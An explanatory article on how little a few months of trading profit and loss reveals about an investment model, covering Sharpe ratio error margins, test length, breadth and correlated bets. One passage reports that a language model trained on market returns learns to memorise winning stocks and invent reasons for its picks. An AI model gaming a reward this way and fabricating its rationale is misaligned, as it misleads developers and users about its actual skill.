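# How much a few months of trading profit and loss can say about an investment model

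## What profit and loss is supposed to show about a model

An investment model is a procedure, now almost always a computer program, that takes in market information and produces decisions about what to buy and sell. Its profit and loss is the money its positions gain or lose over some period. Most such models are meant to make money, so a developer who wants to know whether one works will often run it on live prices for a few weeks or months and look at the total. This total is a *realised* result, meaning it happened in the market rather than in a forecast or simulation. Chang, Zhu and Chen (2026), in *ValueBlindBench*, a test protocol for AI-written investment reasoning, call realised returns the "eventual arbiter" of investment quality. They add that these returns come too late and are too noisy to guide many of the decisions developers have to make in the meantime.

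### What a model puts out

The simplest kind of model is a rule-based signal, a fixed formula that turns past prices into a position. Trend following, for example, buys what has been rising and sells what has been falling. Funds have traded this way since the early 1980s. Managed-futures funds, many of which use such rules, held $340 billion at the end of 2024, according to figures cited in *The Science and Practice of Trend-Following Systems* (Sepp and Lucic, 2026).

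The version that Sepp and Lucic analyse most closely trades futures, which are contracts to buy or sell something at a later date. Each day the rule divides the contract's return by the size of its recent swings, so that a 1% move counts for more in a calm market than in a volatile one. The signal is the average of these scaled returns, with more weight on recent days. The position is the signal times a target level of risk, divided by the contract's own risk. With a signal of 1, a target of 15% a year and a contract that swings by 30% a year, the rule holds a position worth half the account. When the signal is negative, the rule sells short, so it profits if the price falls.

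A trained predictor learns its formula from data. *Sharpe Ratio Inference after Machine Learning* (Barendse and Cheng, 2026) studies models that forecast next-period returns for a large set of stocks from company characteristics and the state of the economy. A second step turns the forecasts into trades. For a long-short portfolio, the model ranks the stocks by forecast, buys the top tenth and sells short the bottom tenth. With 1,000 stocks, that means 100 purchases and 100 short sales of equal size. For a market-timing portfolio, the model combines the forecasts into one for the whole index and holds more of the index when that forecast is high.

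Profit and loss therefore reflects both the forecast and its conversion into positions. Barendse and Cheng found that the strongest long-short portfolios beat market benchmarks by a statistically significant margin, while none of the market-timing portfolios did, although both kinds of portfolio used the same forecasting approach.

*LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha* (Wang, 2026) describes a language-model agent as a program that gathers prices, indicators and news into a prompt, asks a large language model what to buy and sell, and sends the answer to a broker or a simulator. In the paper's benchmark, the agent makes decisions after every fifth market close. It sees 56 large US stocks and replies with a list of orders, each of which buys a stock up to a certain share of the account, sells part of a holding, or moves a holding to a target size. An empty list leaves the portfolio unchanged.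 In *Trading-R1*, Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to give only one of five ratings, from strong buy to strong sell, so a rule is still needed to decide how much to buy.

Forecasts, ratings and orders are awkward to compare with one another. Once they have been turned into positions, anyone can compare them by profit and loss, which is calculated by multiplying each position by the change in its price, adding up the results and subtracting the costs.

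### Turning a profit into a measurement

Suppose an account starts a quarter with $1,000,000 and ends it, after costs, with $1,035,000. The profit and loss is $35,000 and the return is 3.5%. If cash paid 4% a year, the account could have earned about 1% over the quarter without a model. The *excess return* is the account's return minus the return on cash, here about 2.5%.

Whether profit is measured after costs matters a good deal. The trading costs that Sepp and Lucic assume in their simulations reduce a trend-following system's return by about one to two percentage points a year, depending on how fast it trades. Costs can take a much larger share of the return of a model with a thin edge. *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a review of 18 studies, cites a reproduction of one well-known agent system in which costs cut the Sharpe ratio, a measure of return against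 risk, from 0.43 to 0.22.

*Volatility* is the standard deviation of returns, conventionally quoted per year. Sepp and Lucic give an average volatility of 17% for futures on the S&P 500, an index of large US companies. An investment with that volatility returns within 17 percentage points of its average in roughly two years out of three.

O'Connor's *Revisiting Hypothesis Testing with the Sharpe Ratio* defines the *Sharpe ratio* as the average excess return divided by the volatility, both measured over the same periods. William Sharpe proposed the ratio in 1966 for comparing mutual funds. A model that earns 10% a year above cash with a volatility of 10% has a Sharpe ratio of 1.0, and one that earns the same 10% with a volatility of 20% has a ratio of 0.5. The ratio divides by volatility because profit alone depends on the size of the positions. Doubling every position doubles a model's expected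 gain, but it also doubles the volatility, so the ratio stays the same.

A *benchmark* is the return on some simple alternative. By Wang's figures, SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, returned 12.1% between January 2 and November 11, 2026. A stock-trading model that made 10% over those months would have made money but done worse than holding the fund. Whether a model beats its benchmark can depend on which alternative is chosen. In 2020 SPY returned 17.2%, while equal holdings of Wang's 56 stocks returned 40.1%, because a list of today's large companies includes only companies that stayed large. A model that made 30% that year would have beaten SPY by 13 points and trailed the equal holdings by 10.

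All of these figures come from one finite record. *The Statistics of Sharpe Ratios* (Lo, 2002) starts from the fact that nobody knows a strategy's expected return or volatility, so both have to be estimated, with some error. The *measured* Sharpe ratio, calculated from the available record, can therefore differ from the *true* Sharpe ratio, which is the long-run value a model would show if its conditions never changed.

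The *standard error* is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value. For an average yearly return, it equals the volatility divided by the square root of the number of years, if one day's return doesn't help predict the next. With a volatility of 10% and one year of data, the standard error is 10 percentage points. The *t-statistic* is the estimate divided by its standard error, so a model that earned 10% above cash in that year has a t-statistic of 1. The usual threshold for ruling out luck is about 2. A model with no edge has a t-statistic above 2 or below −2 about one time in twenty.

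Pav (2021), in *Notes on the Sharpe ratio*, remarks that most practitioners seem unaware that the Sharpe ratio and the t-statistic are the same thing, apart from a factor for the length of the record:

t-statistic = measured annual Sharpe ratio × √(number of years)

*End-to-End Parametric Portfolio Policies for Cross-Asset Futures Timing* (2026) compares a transformer, the type of neural network behind language models, with simple trading rules. Across all the futures markets combined, the transformer had a Sharpe ratio of 0.55 and a t-statistic of about 2, which by the formula takes roughly thirteen years of data. The t-statistic was below the study's threshold of 2.69, which was raised to account for testing seven groups of markets, since more tests make a lucky result more likely. Showing that a model beats a simple alternative is usually harder than showing that it makes money. Holding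 every market in equal amounts had a Sharpe ratio of 0.52, and the estimated probability that the transformer outperforms equal holdings was only 0.59.

### Why realised results appeal

Much of the appeal of profit and loss as a measure is that money is a common unit. A fixed rule, a neural network and a chatbot can all trade the same market on the same days, and nobody has to write a grading scheme first. *Who Is the Best AI FX Trader*, from the University of Hong Kong's business school, compares ten families of language models this way, including GPT, Claude, Gemini and DeepSeek, in the live currency market. Nazari (2025) made a similar case in *Financial Markets*, a talk for the trading firm Susquehanna. He argued that models in markets must act on their predictions under real risk, and that trading exposes how easily they overfit, or learn accidents of past data that do not recur.

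A live test also rules out leakage, which no simulation on past prices (a *backtest*) can fully do. Leakage occurs when information from the test period reaches a model before the backtest begins, for instance through the text on which a language model was trained, and it may make the model look far more skilled than it is. A live test avoids this because, as Wang notes, the future has not happened yet. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) streams live prices and news to its agents for this purpose.

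A live trading record does not always involve real money, however. *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes a fleet of agents recorded from June to August 2026. Most of the accounts were paper accounts, which start with an imaginary $10,000 and trade at live prices. The software filled every paper order at the current market price, with no slippage (the gap between the price a trader expects and the one they get) and no charge for funding the positions. Such a record is free of leakage, but a real account making the same trades would have ended up with a different sum.

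The other attraction is that a realised profit is hard to dispute, whatever anyone thinks of the model's reasoning. But an account could gain $35,000 because the whole market rose or because the model held one lucky stock, so the gain alone doesn't show that the model invests well. Jim Moran, a blogger who co-founded the data provider YipitData, told ThinkAdvisor (2026) that most public AI trading experiments are still too short and too noisy for firm conclusions.

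### What developers do with the number

Developers most often use profit and loss to choose between versions of a model. Xu and colleagues report that the builders of FinMem, a language-model agent with a layered memory, set how much risk it would take by picking the setting with the highest cumulative return during testing. Researchers also use profit and loss to compare finished agents. *When Agents Trade* (2025) reports that in live trading of Tesla shares, InvestorAgent running on GPT-4.1 returned 40.83% with a Sharpe ratio of 6.47, while DeepFundAgent returned 8.61% with a ratio of 1.39. Most readers would conclude that InvestorAgent is the better trader.

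Barton and colleagues observe that researchers judge trading agents largely by leaderboard profit over hours to days. In the review by Xu and colleagues, 8 of the 10 eligible studies that used real market prices included no continuous test lasting a year or more.

Profit and loss is even harder to interpret for language-model agents, because a language model samples its answers and the same agent can trade differently on the same days. In Wang's benchmark, two runs of one model that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes a program's random choices, ended 5.2 points of return apart on average. That is more than half the 8.7-point gap between the best and worst models of 2026.

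People also use profit and loss to decide whether to give a model real capital. They want to know whether it has any edge after costs, and they commonly decide in stages, moving from a paper account to a small sum and then a larger one. The fleet that Barton and colleagues recorded had a small real-money book alongside its paper accounts, with positions of between $14 and $2,000. Outside investors apply the same test to a fund. In one of Pav's worked cases, a manager's clients want to "see some returns" within a year and will otherwise withdraw their money.

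Paper-trading results can look very strong without being evidence about the model they are meant to test. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports a paper-trading account that returned 34.5% from March 11 to August 28, 2026, when SPY returned 14.4%. The system combines language-model analysts with fixed trading rules, but the account ran on deterministic fallbacks, the rules used when the language models are not. Its 20-point lead over SPY is therefore not evidence about the language models.

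The newest use of profit and loss is as a training reward. In reinforcement learning, a model tries many answers, and the training procedure makes the better-scoring ones more likely. In *Trade-R1*, Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026) had a language model read a day's financial news and write eight answers, each of which picks stocks. In the plain version of the method, an answer's score is the return of its stocks over the next ten days minus the return of the CSI 300, an index of large Chinese companies. The training favours answers that score above the average of the eight.

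Sun and colleagues grant that this reward is objective but warn that a good score may come from luck. They say a model trained on market returns alone learns to memorise the period's winning stocks and invent reasons for choosing them. An unlucky quarter can mislead a developer making a single choice between two versions, and a training run acts on such noisy scores thousands of times without anyone checking each one.

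### Two models and a three-month test

Two imaginary models illustrate the problem. Model A has a true annual Sharpe ratio of 1.0 and Model B has one of 0.5. Both have a volatility of 10% a year, so on average A earns 10% a year above cash and B earns 5%. On $100 million, that is a difference of $5 million a year, and any developer would want to know which model is which. B's ratio is realistic, since the transformer and the equal holdings both achieved about 0.5 on futures.

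Each model gets a three-month live test. The expected excess return over three months is a quarter of the annual figure. The standard deviation shrinks more slowly, with the square root of time, because good and bad days partly cancel. An annual standard deviation of 10% becomes 10% × √¼ = 5%.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True annual Sharpe ratio | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Expected excess return, one year | 10% | 5% |
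| Volatility, one year | 10% | 10% |
| Expected excess return, three months | 2.5% | 1.25% |
| Standard deviation, three months | 5% | 5% |

Model A has about a two-in-three chance of finishing its test between a loss of 2.5% and a gain of 7.5% relative to cash. For Model B, the same range runs from a loss of 3.75% to a gain of 6.25%. The developer knows none of the figures in the table and has only one result for each model at the end of the quarter. The question is how much the developer can learn from those two results about which model is better, or whether either is any good.

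## How signal and noise grow with the length of the test

The three-month figures for Models A and B came from two rules. The expected gain grows in proportion to time, and the standard deviation grows with the square root of time. Together they give a formula for how much a test of any length can reveal.

Model A earns 10% a year above cash, or about 0.04% on an average day, since a year has about 252 trading days. Its volatility of 10% a year is equivalent to a daily standard deviation of about 0.63%. On any one day, the typical effect of luck is therefore about sixteen times the average effect of skill.

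Over many days, the expected gains simply add up. If μ is the model's average excess return per year, a test lasting T years has an expected excess return of μ × T. Standard deviations do not add up in this way. When returns are independent, meaning that one day's return doesn't help predict the next, the quantity that adds up is the variance, which is the square of the standard deviation. If σ is the annual volatility, the variance over T years is σ² × T and the standard deviation is σ × √T. Dividing the expected result by its standard deviation gives the signal-to-noise ratio:

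signal-to-noise ratio = (μ × T) ÷ (σ × √T) = S × √T

Here S is μ ÷ σ, the true annual Sharpe ratio. Position size cancels out, so trading more money does not make a test more informative. Running the test longer does, but it has to run four times as long to double the signal-to-noise ratio.

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Three months | One year | Four years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Model B) | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
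| 1 (Model A) | 0.5 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 |

If returns follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, the signal-to-noise ratio also determines the chance that a test ends in a loss relative to cash. Model A's expected quarterly gain is half a standard deviation, so it loses whenever its return is more than half a standard deviation below the expected value, which happens in 31% of quarters. Model B loses in 40% of quarters, and a model with no skill loses in 50%.

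A developer who drops every model that loses in its first quarter will therefore drop Model A almost one time in three, and will keep a useless model half the time. Model A is good by most standards, yet it has less than a one in four chance of going a year without a losing quarter. Its chance of a loss over a full year is 16%, and over four years it is about 2%.

### Why daily returns do not sharpen the average

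Under the assumptions in an appendix to Merton (1980), *On Estimating the Expected Return on the Market*, a three-month test estimates the average return no more accurately from hundreds of hourly returns than from 63 daily ones. The paper treats the market's return over each short interval as a constant average plus independent random noise. If someone estimates that average from n returns over a period of length T, the variance of the estimate is σ² ÷ T, where σ² is the variance of the return per unit of time, and it does not depend on n.

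The average logarithmic return per year depends only on an account's first value, its last value and the time between them. A logarithmic return is the natural logarithm of the end value divided by the start value, and the logarithmic returns over successive periods add up to the logarithmic return over the whole period. Suppose an account goes from $1,000,000 to $1,040,000, falls to $1,010,000 and ends at $1,035,000. The three logarithmic returns are 3.92%, −2.93% and 2.45%. They add up to 3.44%, which is also the logarithm of 1,035,000 ÷ 1,000,000, because the values in between cancel out. An hourly record of the account therefore contains no more information about the average return than its opening and closing balances do.

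Unlike the average return, volatility can be estimated more precisely by measuring returns more often over the same period, because it depends on the ups and downs that cancel out in the average. Merton calculated that the standard error of a variance estimate is about nineteen times as large with annual returns as with daily returns over the same years.

A textbook chapter, *Statistical Properties of the GWN Model Estimates*, derives the corresponding formulas for returns that are independent and normally distributed ("GWN" is short for Gaussian white noise). The standard error of a volatility estimate is approximately the volatility divided by √(2n). With 63 daily returns, √126 is about 11.2, so the estimate is typically within 9% of the true value. A three-month test of a model with 10% volatility gives these standard errors:

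| Returns recorded | Number in three months | Volatility | Average annual return | Annual Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weekly | 13 | 20% of its value | 20 percentage points | about 2 |
| Daily | 63 | 9% of its value | 20 percentage points | about 2 |
| Hourly | about 410 | 3.5% of its value | 20 percentage points | about 2 |

Dividing the 10% annual volatility by √¼, for a quarter of a year, gives the uncertainty of 20 percentage points in the annual return. Dividing that by the volatility gives the uncertainty of 2 in the Sharpe ratio. Lo's formula, which also allows for error in the volatility, gives nearly the same figure. A quarter of daily results can show that a model meant to run at 10% volatility is really running at 15%, but it can hardly distinguish a Sharpe ratio of 1 from one of −1.

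The chapter's worked example uses 172 monthly returns, more than fourteen years of data. Microsoft's estimated monthly volatility was 10.0%, with a standard error of 0.54 percentage points, about a twentieth of the estimate. Its average monthly return was 0.41%, with a standard error of 0.76 points, almost twice the estimate. For the S&P 500's average monthly return, the 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value 95% of the time, ran from -0.56% to 0.90%. The data were not enough to tell whether either average return was positive.

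Merton's data cover 52 years of New York Stock Exchange returns, from July 1926 to June 1978. The monthly excess return averaged 0.655%, with a standard deviation of 5.881%. These figures give an annual Sharpe ratio of about 0.39 and a t-statistic of about 2.8. It therefore took decades of returns to show clearly that American stocks beat Treasury bills, though few people would call stocks a marginal investment. Merton concluded that, over periods when the market's average return and variance are roughly constant, daily data can give a reasonable estimate of variance, but estimates of expected return are "subject to so much error as to be almost useless."

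Finer sampling improves volatility estimates only up to a point. Merton pointed out that the closing value of an index uses each stock's last trade, which may be hours old. Some of today's news then appears in tomorrow's return, and daily swings look smaller than they are. From 1962 to 1978 data, he estimated that uncorrected daily changes captured only about 59% of the market's true variance.

Data other than returns can make an estimate of the average return more precise. *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of the Equity Premium* (Avdis and Wachter, 2013) combines returns with the ratio of dividends to prices, because a sample average becomes more precise only as the record gets longer, and older data may be less relevant to the present. If prices have risen much faster than dividends, part of the past return came from investors paying more for the same dividends, and a forecaster shouldn't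 expect this to continue. The method estimates how much of the past return came from this kind of luck and removes it. For the years after 1952, it lowers the estimated average excess return on US stocks from 6.4% to 5.1% a year.

In Avdis and Wachter's simulations, the standard error fell from 0.089% to 0.050% a month, as much as it would have fallen with a record about three times as long. The improvement depends on a statistical model that links returns to dividends, and a trading program's profit record has no obvious counterpart to a dividend yield. Still, anyone who wants to know the program's average return sooner needs information besides its returns.

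### How long a test has to be

The signal-to-noise ratio is also the t-statistic that a model can expect, so setting S × √T equal to 2 gives the time a model needs to reach the usual threshold on average:

T = (2 ÷ S)² years

Model A needs four years to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and Model B needs sixteen. These figures are too optimistic for planning a test, because the measured t-statistic varies around its expected value with a standard deviation of about 1. A four-year test of Model A would therefore fall short of 2 about half the time, even though the model really works.

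*Power* is the chance that a test detects an edge that is really there, and researchers often aim for 80%. Suppose the developer uses a one-sided test at the 5% level, which counts only gains as evidence of skill and lets one useless model in twenty through. The threshold for the t-statistic is then 1.64. For the measured value to clear it 80% of the time, the expected value has to be 0.84 higher, at about 2.49. Setting S × √T to 2.49 and squaring gives:

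T = 6.2 ÷ S² years

| True annual Sharpe ratio | Expected t-statistic of 2 | 80% power, one-sided 5% test |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (Model B) | 16 years | 25 years |
| 1 (Model A) | 4 years | 6 years |
| 2 | 1 year | 1.5 years |
| 4 | 3 months | 5 months |

The required test length is inversely proportional to the square of the Sharpe ratio, so a model with half the Sharpe ratio needs a test four times as long. This is why small differences in assumed skill lead to very different answers about whether a test is long enough.

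The formula also gives the Sharpe ratio that a test of a given length can detect. A three-month test has 80% power only if the Sharpe ratio is about 5 or higher. At the one-sided 5% level, Model A passes this test about 13% of the time, Model B about 8%, and a model with no skill 5%. Most good models therefore fail, and a pass is only weak evidence of skill because models with no skill pass not much less often.

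All of these lengths assume that the true Sharpe ratio stays constant. Few developers will leave a model unchanged for six years, let alone twenty-five, and the market will change in that time too. Merton remarked that expected returns are even harder to estimate if they change over time. A model with a modest edge may well not last as long as the test it requires.

### The claim that the ratio is "near unity"

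Chang and colleagues, citing Lo, write that realised profit and loss "on sub-multi-year windows has signal-to-noise ratios near unity". This means that over periods shorter than several years, the expected gain is about as large as the standard deviation around it.

By the formula S × √T, this is right for a Sharpe ratio of 1 and a test of one year. Between six months and two years, Model A's ratio runs from 0.7 to 1.4, which is close enough. But the signal-to-noise ratio depends on both the Sharpe ratio and the length of the test, and Chang and colleagues specify neither. Over a quarter, Model A's ratio is 0.5 and Model B's is 0.25. Model B takes four years to reach 1. In a contest of five trading days, longer than some of the leaderboards Barton and colleagues describe, Model A's ratio is 0.14.

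For most models and most live tests, then, the signal-to-noise ratio is lower than the "near unity" that Chang and colleagues give. Even at a ratio of exactly 1, a model with real skill has a 16% chance of losing money over the test and only a 16% chance of a t-statistic above 2. For models with ordinary Sharpe ratios, their case against relying on short records is therefore stronger than their figure implies.

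A developer could learn a great deal from a few months of profit and loss if the model's true Sharpe ratio were very high. After one quarter, the signal-to-noise ratio is 2 for a model with a true annual Sharpe ratio of 4, and 5 for a model with one of 10.

### How a model earns a Sharpe ratio that high

A very high Sharpe ratio seldom comes from forecasting any one price very well. It usually comes from making a small edge work many times over. In 1989 Richard Grinold put this into a formula that he called the fundamental law of active management. The CFA Institute's *Technical Appendix to Analysis of Active Portfolio Management*, from the professional body for investment analysts, gives its basic form:

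information ratio = information coefficient × √breadth

The *information ratio* is a model's average return above a benchmark, divided by the volatility of that difference. It is the Sharpe ratio with the benchmark in place of cash. The *information coefficient* is the correlation between the model's forecasts and the actual outcomes. *Breadth* is the number of independent bets the model makes in a year.

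A correlation of 0.05 between forecasts and outcomes is small. For simple up-or-down forecasts, it corresponds to being right 52.5% of the time. With 100 independent bets a year, it yields an information ratio of 0.05 × √100 = 0.5, the same as Model B's Sharpe ratio. With 10,000 independent bets a year, it yields 0.05 × √10,000 = 5. As before, the square root appears because expected gains grow in proportion to the number of bets, while the standard deviation grows with the square root of that number.

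Combining the law with the formula for test length gives a signal-to-noise ratio equal to the information coefficient times the square root of the number of independent bets made during the test, however long the test lasts. With a coefficient of 0.05, a model needs 1,600 independent bets for an expected t-statistic of 2. That takes sixteen years at 100 bets a year and about two months at 10,000 a year.

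A model that makes a fresh forecast every hour places thousands of bets, each with its own outcome. If each bet carries the same small edge, the model has a higher Sharpe ratio than one that makes fewer such bets, and S × √T reaches 2 sooner. This is consistent with Merton's result that dividing a record into smaller pieces does not improve the estimate of its average return. A model that buys a stock in January and holds it until December has made one bet, even if its value is recorded every hour.

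### Bets that win and lose together

Grinold's law depends heavily on the bets being independent. If 100 bets of equal size each have a standard deviation of 1 and an expected gain of 0.05, their total expected gain is 5. If they are independent, the variance of the total is 100 and its standard deviation is 10, so the ratio of expected gain to standard deviation is 0.5. If instead every pair of bets has a correlation of 0.1, perhaps because they are all purchases of stocks that tend to rise and fall with the market, each of the 9,900 ordered pairs adds 0.1 to the variance, which becomes 1,090. The standard deviation is then 33, and the ratio falls to 0.15.

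The CFA Institute's appendix gives the general formula for N bets that all share the same correlation, ρ:

breadth = N ÷ (1 + (N − 1) × ρ)

For 100 bets correlated at 0.1, the breadth is 100 ÷ 10.9, or about 9. Adding more bets with the same correlation barely helps, since breadth cannot exceed 1 ÷ ρ, which is 10 here.

| Number of bets | Breadth if uncorrelated | Breadth at a correlation of 0.01 | Breadth at a correlation of 0.1 |
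|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 50 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 91 | 9.9 |
| 10,000 | 10,000 | 99 | 10 |

Counting a model's trades can therefore badly overstate how much evidence a test contains. The agent in Wang's benchmark chooses among 56 stocks about 50 times a year, which makes about 2,800 stock decisions. If it held all the stocks and their returns were correlated at 0.3, the 56 holdings would count as about three independent bets at each decision, or 160 in a year. With an information coefficient of 0.05, its Sharpe ratio would be about 0.6, and its expected t-statistic would take ten years to reach 2. Even this estimate assumes that the agent chooses its holdings independently each time, when in practice it would probably keep many of them.

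The penalty depends on the direction of the bets as well as on the assets. In the appendix, a second adjustment raises the skill term while correlation lowers the breadth. If a model buys 50 stocks and sells short 50 others, a rise in the whole market helps one half of the portfolio and hurts the other. The common movement cancels, so the variance of the total is 90 instead of 1,090, and the ratio is 0.53, slightly better than with uncorrelated stocks. This is one reason investors build long-short portfolios. In practice the cancellation is always incomplete, because stocks also move together by industry, by size and for other reasons, and simply balancing purchases against short sales doesn't remove those movements.

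Another problem for balanced portfolios is that a model's skill varies over time. *Active Risk and Information Ratio* proposes a better estimate of the information ratio, which is the average information coefficient divided by the standard deviation of that coefficient over time. Suppose a model ranks 1,000 stocks every month with an average coefficient of 0.05. Grinold's law, with 12,000 bets a year, implies an information ratio of about 5.5. If the model's true skill also varies from month to month with a standard deviation of 0.1, its forecasts are negatively correlated with returns across the whole list in some months, and the annual ratio is only about 1.7. The developer would then need well over a year of results to expect a t-statistic of 2, compared with about seven weeks under Grinold's law.

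*Estimation Error and the 'Fundamental Law of Active Management'* (2019) disputes the common advice, based on the law, that adding securities, adding forecasting factors, trading more often or removing constraints will improve a portfolio. Its simulations found that applying the law in these ways is often unreliable and self-defeating. The fuller version of the law in the CFA Institute's appendix accounts for constraints by multiplying the result by a *transfer coefficient*, which is 1 when the portfolio follows the forecasts exactly and lower when rules, such as a ban on short selling, prevent this. But it still takes the forecasts' quality as given, and the ten-thousandth bet is rarely as good as the first. I would therefore treat Grinold's law as an upper limit on how much breadth can improve performance.

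### High-frequency trading

High-frequency trading firms come closest to the ideal of many small, nearly independent bets. Virtu Financial, one of the largest, is a market maker, which means it continuously offers to buy at one price and sell at a slightly higher one, and earns the difference. According to its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2014), filed before it sold shares to the public, Virtu had one losing day in the 1,278 trading days from January 2009 to February 2014. Yet in the first quarter of 2014, when it made about 3.2 million trades a day, 49.6% of them were not profitable.

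The chart of daily trading income in Virtu's filing gives an estimated average of about $1.5 million a day and a standard deviation of about $0.5 million. The signal-to-noise ratio is therefore about 3 for a single day and nearly 50 for a year. Model A would need nine years to reach the same ratio that Virtu reaches in one day.

Even Virtu's trades are far from independent, though. If they were, and if gains and losses were equal in size, an edge of 0.8% on 3.2 million trades would give a daily ratio of about 14. A ratio of 3 suggests that the trades counted as roughly 140,000 independent bets, or fewer than one for every twenty trades. This estimate is crude because gains and losses actually differ in size. Daily trading income also somewhat overstates how well the business does, because it leaves out much of the firm's overhead. In 2013 Virtu's adjusted net trading income was $414.5 million,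 and its net income was $182.2 million. The firm also says that it avoids predictive trading, so its edge comes from the gap between its buying and selling prices and only loosely fits a law about forecasts.

A company preparing to sell shares on the strength of a spotless record is not a typical case. *Risk and Return in High-Frequency Trading* (Baron, Brogaard and colleagues, 2017) identified 16 high-frequency firms from data on every trade in 25 large Swedish stocks from 2010 to 2014, including the traders' names. The median firm had an annual Sharpe ratio of 1.61 before fees, and the firm at the 90th percentile had one of 11.1. The fastest firms did better than slower ones because they caught more opportunities, which is breadth in Grinold's sense, and not because they earned more per krona traded.

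A firm with a true ratio of 11.1 would have an expected t-statistic of 2 after about eight trading days, and a test with 80% power would take less than three weeks. A firm with a ratio of 1.61 would need about a year and a half to reach an expected t-statistic of 2, and nearly two and a half years for 80% power. At its measured ratio, the median firm would have a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.8 in a three-month test. Baron and colleagues could not see the firms' trades in futures and options, so some of the measured swings may come from positions that a firm had hedged elsewhere, and the true ratios could be higher.

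## The margin of error of a Sharpe ratio

The test lengths for the Swedish high-frequency firms were calculated as if each firm's measured Sharpe ratio were its true one. A developer who finishes a test knows only the measured ratio and has to estimate how far the true one might be from it. Lo worked out this margin of error under several assumptions about returns.

The simplest case assumes that returns are independent and identically distributed. "Identically distributed" means that the average, volatility and shape of the distribution stay the same throughout the record. Real returns are often correlated from month to month or have more extreme days than a bell curve would have, but the corrections for these problems all start from this case.

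### Where the error comes from

A measured Sharpe ratio is an estimated average return divided by an estimated volatility, and both estimates have errors. As before, with N returns the standard error is σ ÷ √N for the average and about σ ÷ √(2N) for the volatility, where σ is now the volatility of a single return.

Lo combined the two errors with the delta method, a standard statistical technique that treats a smooth formula as a straight line over short distances. A small error in an input therefore changes the result by about the error times the slope of the formula at that point. If the volatility is 0.63% a day, overestimating the average by 0.063 percentage points raises the ratio by 0.1. Underestimating the volatility by 1% raises the ratio by about 1%.

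Squaring the two effects gives their variances. The average contributes 1 ÷ N and the volatility contributes SR² ÷ 2N, where SR is the Sharpe ratio. When returns follow a bell curve, the two errors are unrelated, so the variances simply add up:

standard error of SR = √((1 + SR² ÷ 2) ÷ N)

SR here is the ratio *per period*, so it is daily if the N returns are daily and monthly if they are monthly. Nobody knows the true ratio, so users put in the measured one. Pav writes that Johnson and Welch published an equivalent result for the t-statistic sixty years before Lo, and that dividing by N − 1 instead of N gives more reliable intervals when the record is short.

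Almost all of the error normally comes from estimating the average return. Model A's true annual ratio of 1 is a daily ratio of 1 ÷ √252, or 0.063. In a three-month test with 63 daily returns, the error in the average contributes 0.126 to the standard error of the daily ratio, twice the ratio. The error in the volatility estimate contributes 9% of the ratio, or less than 0.006. The squares of the two contributions add, so the total standard error is still 0.126.

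Deng, Dulaney and McCann (2012) point out in *Sharpe Ratio Practice Note* that volatility becomes the main source of error when the ratio is above 2. The mean return and the volatility contribute equally to the error at a ratio of 1.41 per period, which is an annual ratio of 4.9 for monthly returns and 22 for daily ones. Virtu's daily ratio of about 3 is above that point, so its margin of error comes mostly from the volatility. Even so, 63 days of returns would place its daily ratio between about 2.4 and 3.6, well above zero.

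*Post Selection Estimation of Sharpe Ratios* (2026) puts the highest true Sharpe ratio to expect at roughly 0.16 a day, or 2.5 a year. At that level, the volatility term raises the standard error by only 0.6%.

### Three months, one year and five years

People usually quote the ratio per year, so the standard error needs converting too. Both are multiplied by the square root of the number of returns in a year. If q is that number, S the annual ratio and T the length of the record in years, the formula becomes:

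standard error of S = √((1 + S² ÷ 2q) ÷ T)

Suppose Model A's measured annual ratio over its three-month test is exactly 1, its true value. With daily returns, q is 252 and S² ÷ 2q is 0.002, so the standard error is √(1.002 ÷ 0.25), or 2.0. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the measured ratio, from −2.9 to 4.9.

| Record with a measured annual ratio of 1 | Returns | Standard error | 95% interval |
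|---|---|---|---|
| Three months, daily returns | 63 | 2.0 | −2.9 to 4.9 |
| One year, monthly returns | 12 | 1.0 | −1.0 to 3.0 |
| Five years, monthly returns | 60 | 0.46 | 0.1 to 1.9 |
| Ten years, monthly returns | 120 | 0.32 | 0.4 to 1.6 |

The developer knows that Model A had a good quarter but can't rule out that it loses money in the long run. After three months, the lower end of the interval is above zero only if the measured ratio exceeds 3.9. For a model with 10% volatility, that means a gain of almost 10% above cash in one quarter. Model A would reach that ratio in about 7% of quarters.

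After five years the interval just excludes zero. It is still too wide to tell Model A from Model B, since 0.5 and 1.5 both lie well inside it.

The US stock market's record from 2011 to 2020 is a real example much like the last row. *Performance Estimation with the Sharpe Ratio* gives an interval of 0.37 to 1.64 for that decade, which puts the measured ratio at about 1. Allowing for skewed and fat-tailed returns widens the interval only slightly, to between 0.34 and 1.67. Over the full record of 1,128 months, the market's ratio was 0.61, which is well below the decade's estimate but inside both intervals.

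### The units trap

Lo's formula needs the ratio and the number of returns in matching units, which is easy to get wrong. For ten years of monthly returns, the correct margin around an annual ratio of 1 is 0.63. Mistakenly putting the annual ratio into the formula with N = 120 months gives a standard error of √(1.5 ÷ 120), or 0.11, and a margin of 0.22.

That smaller margin appears in the note by Deng and colleagues, which gives a 95% interval of 0.781 to 1.219 for a ratio of 1 estimated from ten years of monthly returns. The interval is correct if the ratio is monthly, which is equivalent to an annual ratio of about 3.5. But the example doesn't specify the unit, and the ratios in the note's opening example, 0.6 and 0.5, are annual. A reader who assumes the 1 is also annual will think the estimate is almost three times as precise as it is.

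Benhamou (2018), in *Connecting Sharpe ratio and Student t-statistic, and beyond*, calculates an interval of 0.21 to 1.79 for a ratio of 1 from twelve monthly returns. He says this very wide range shows how imprecise the Sharpe ratio is. For an annual ratio of 1, the interval should be wider still, from −1.0 to 3.0. The narrower interval wrongly excludes zero, so a manager with a single year of ordinary results could use it to claim proof of skill. Benhamou's five-year interval, 0.68 to 1.32, is also too narrow if the ratio is annual, and would seem to rule out Model B's ratio of 0.5.

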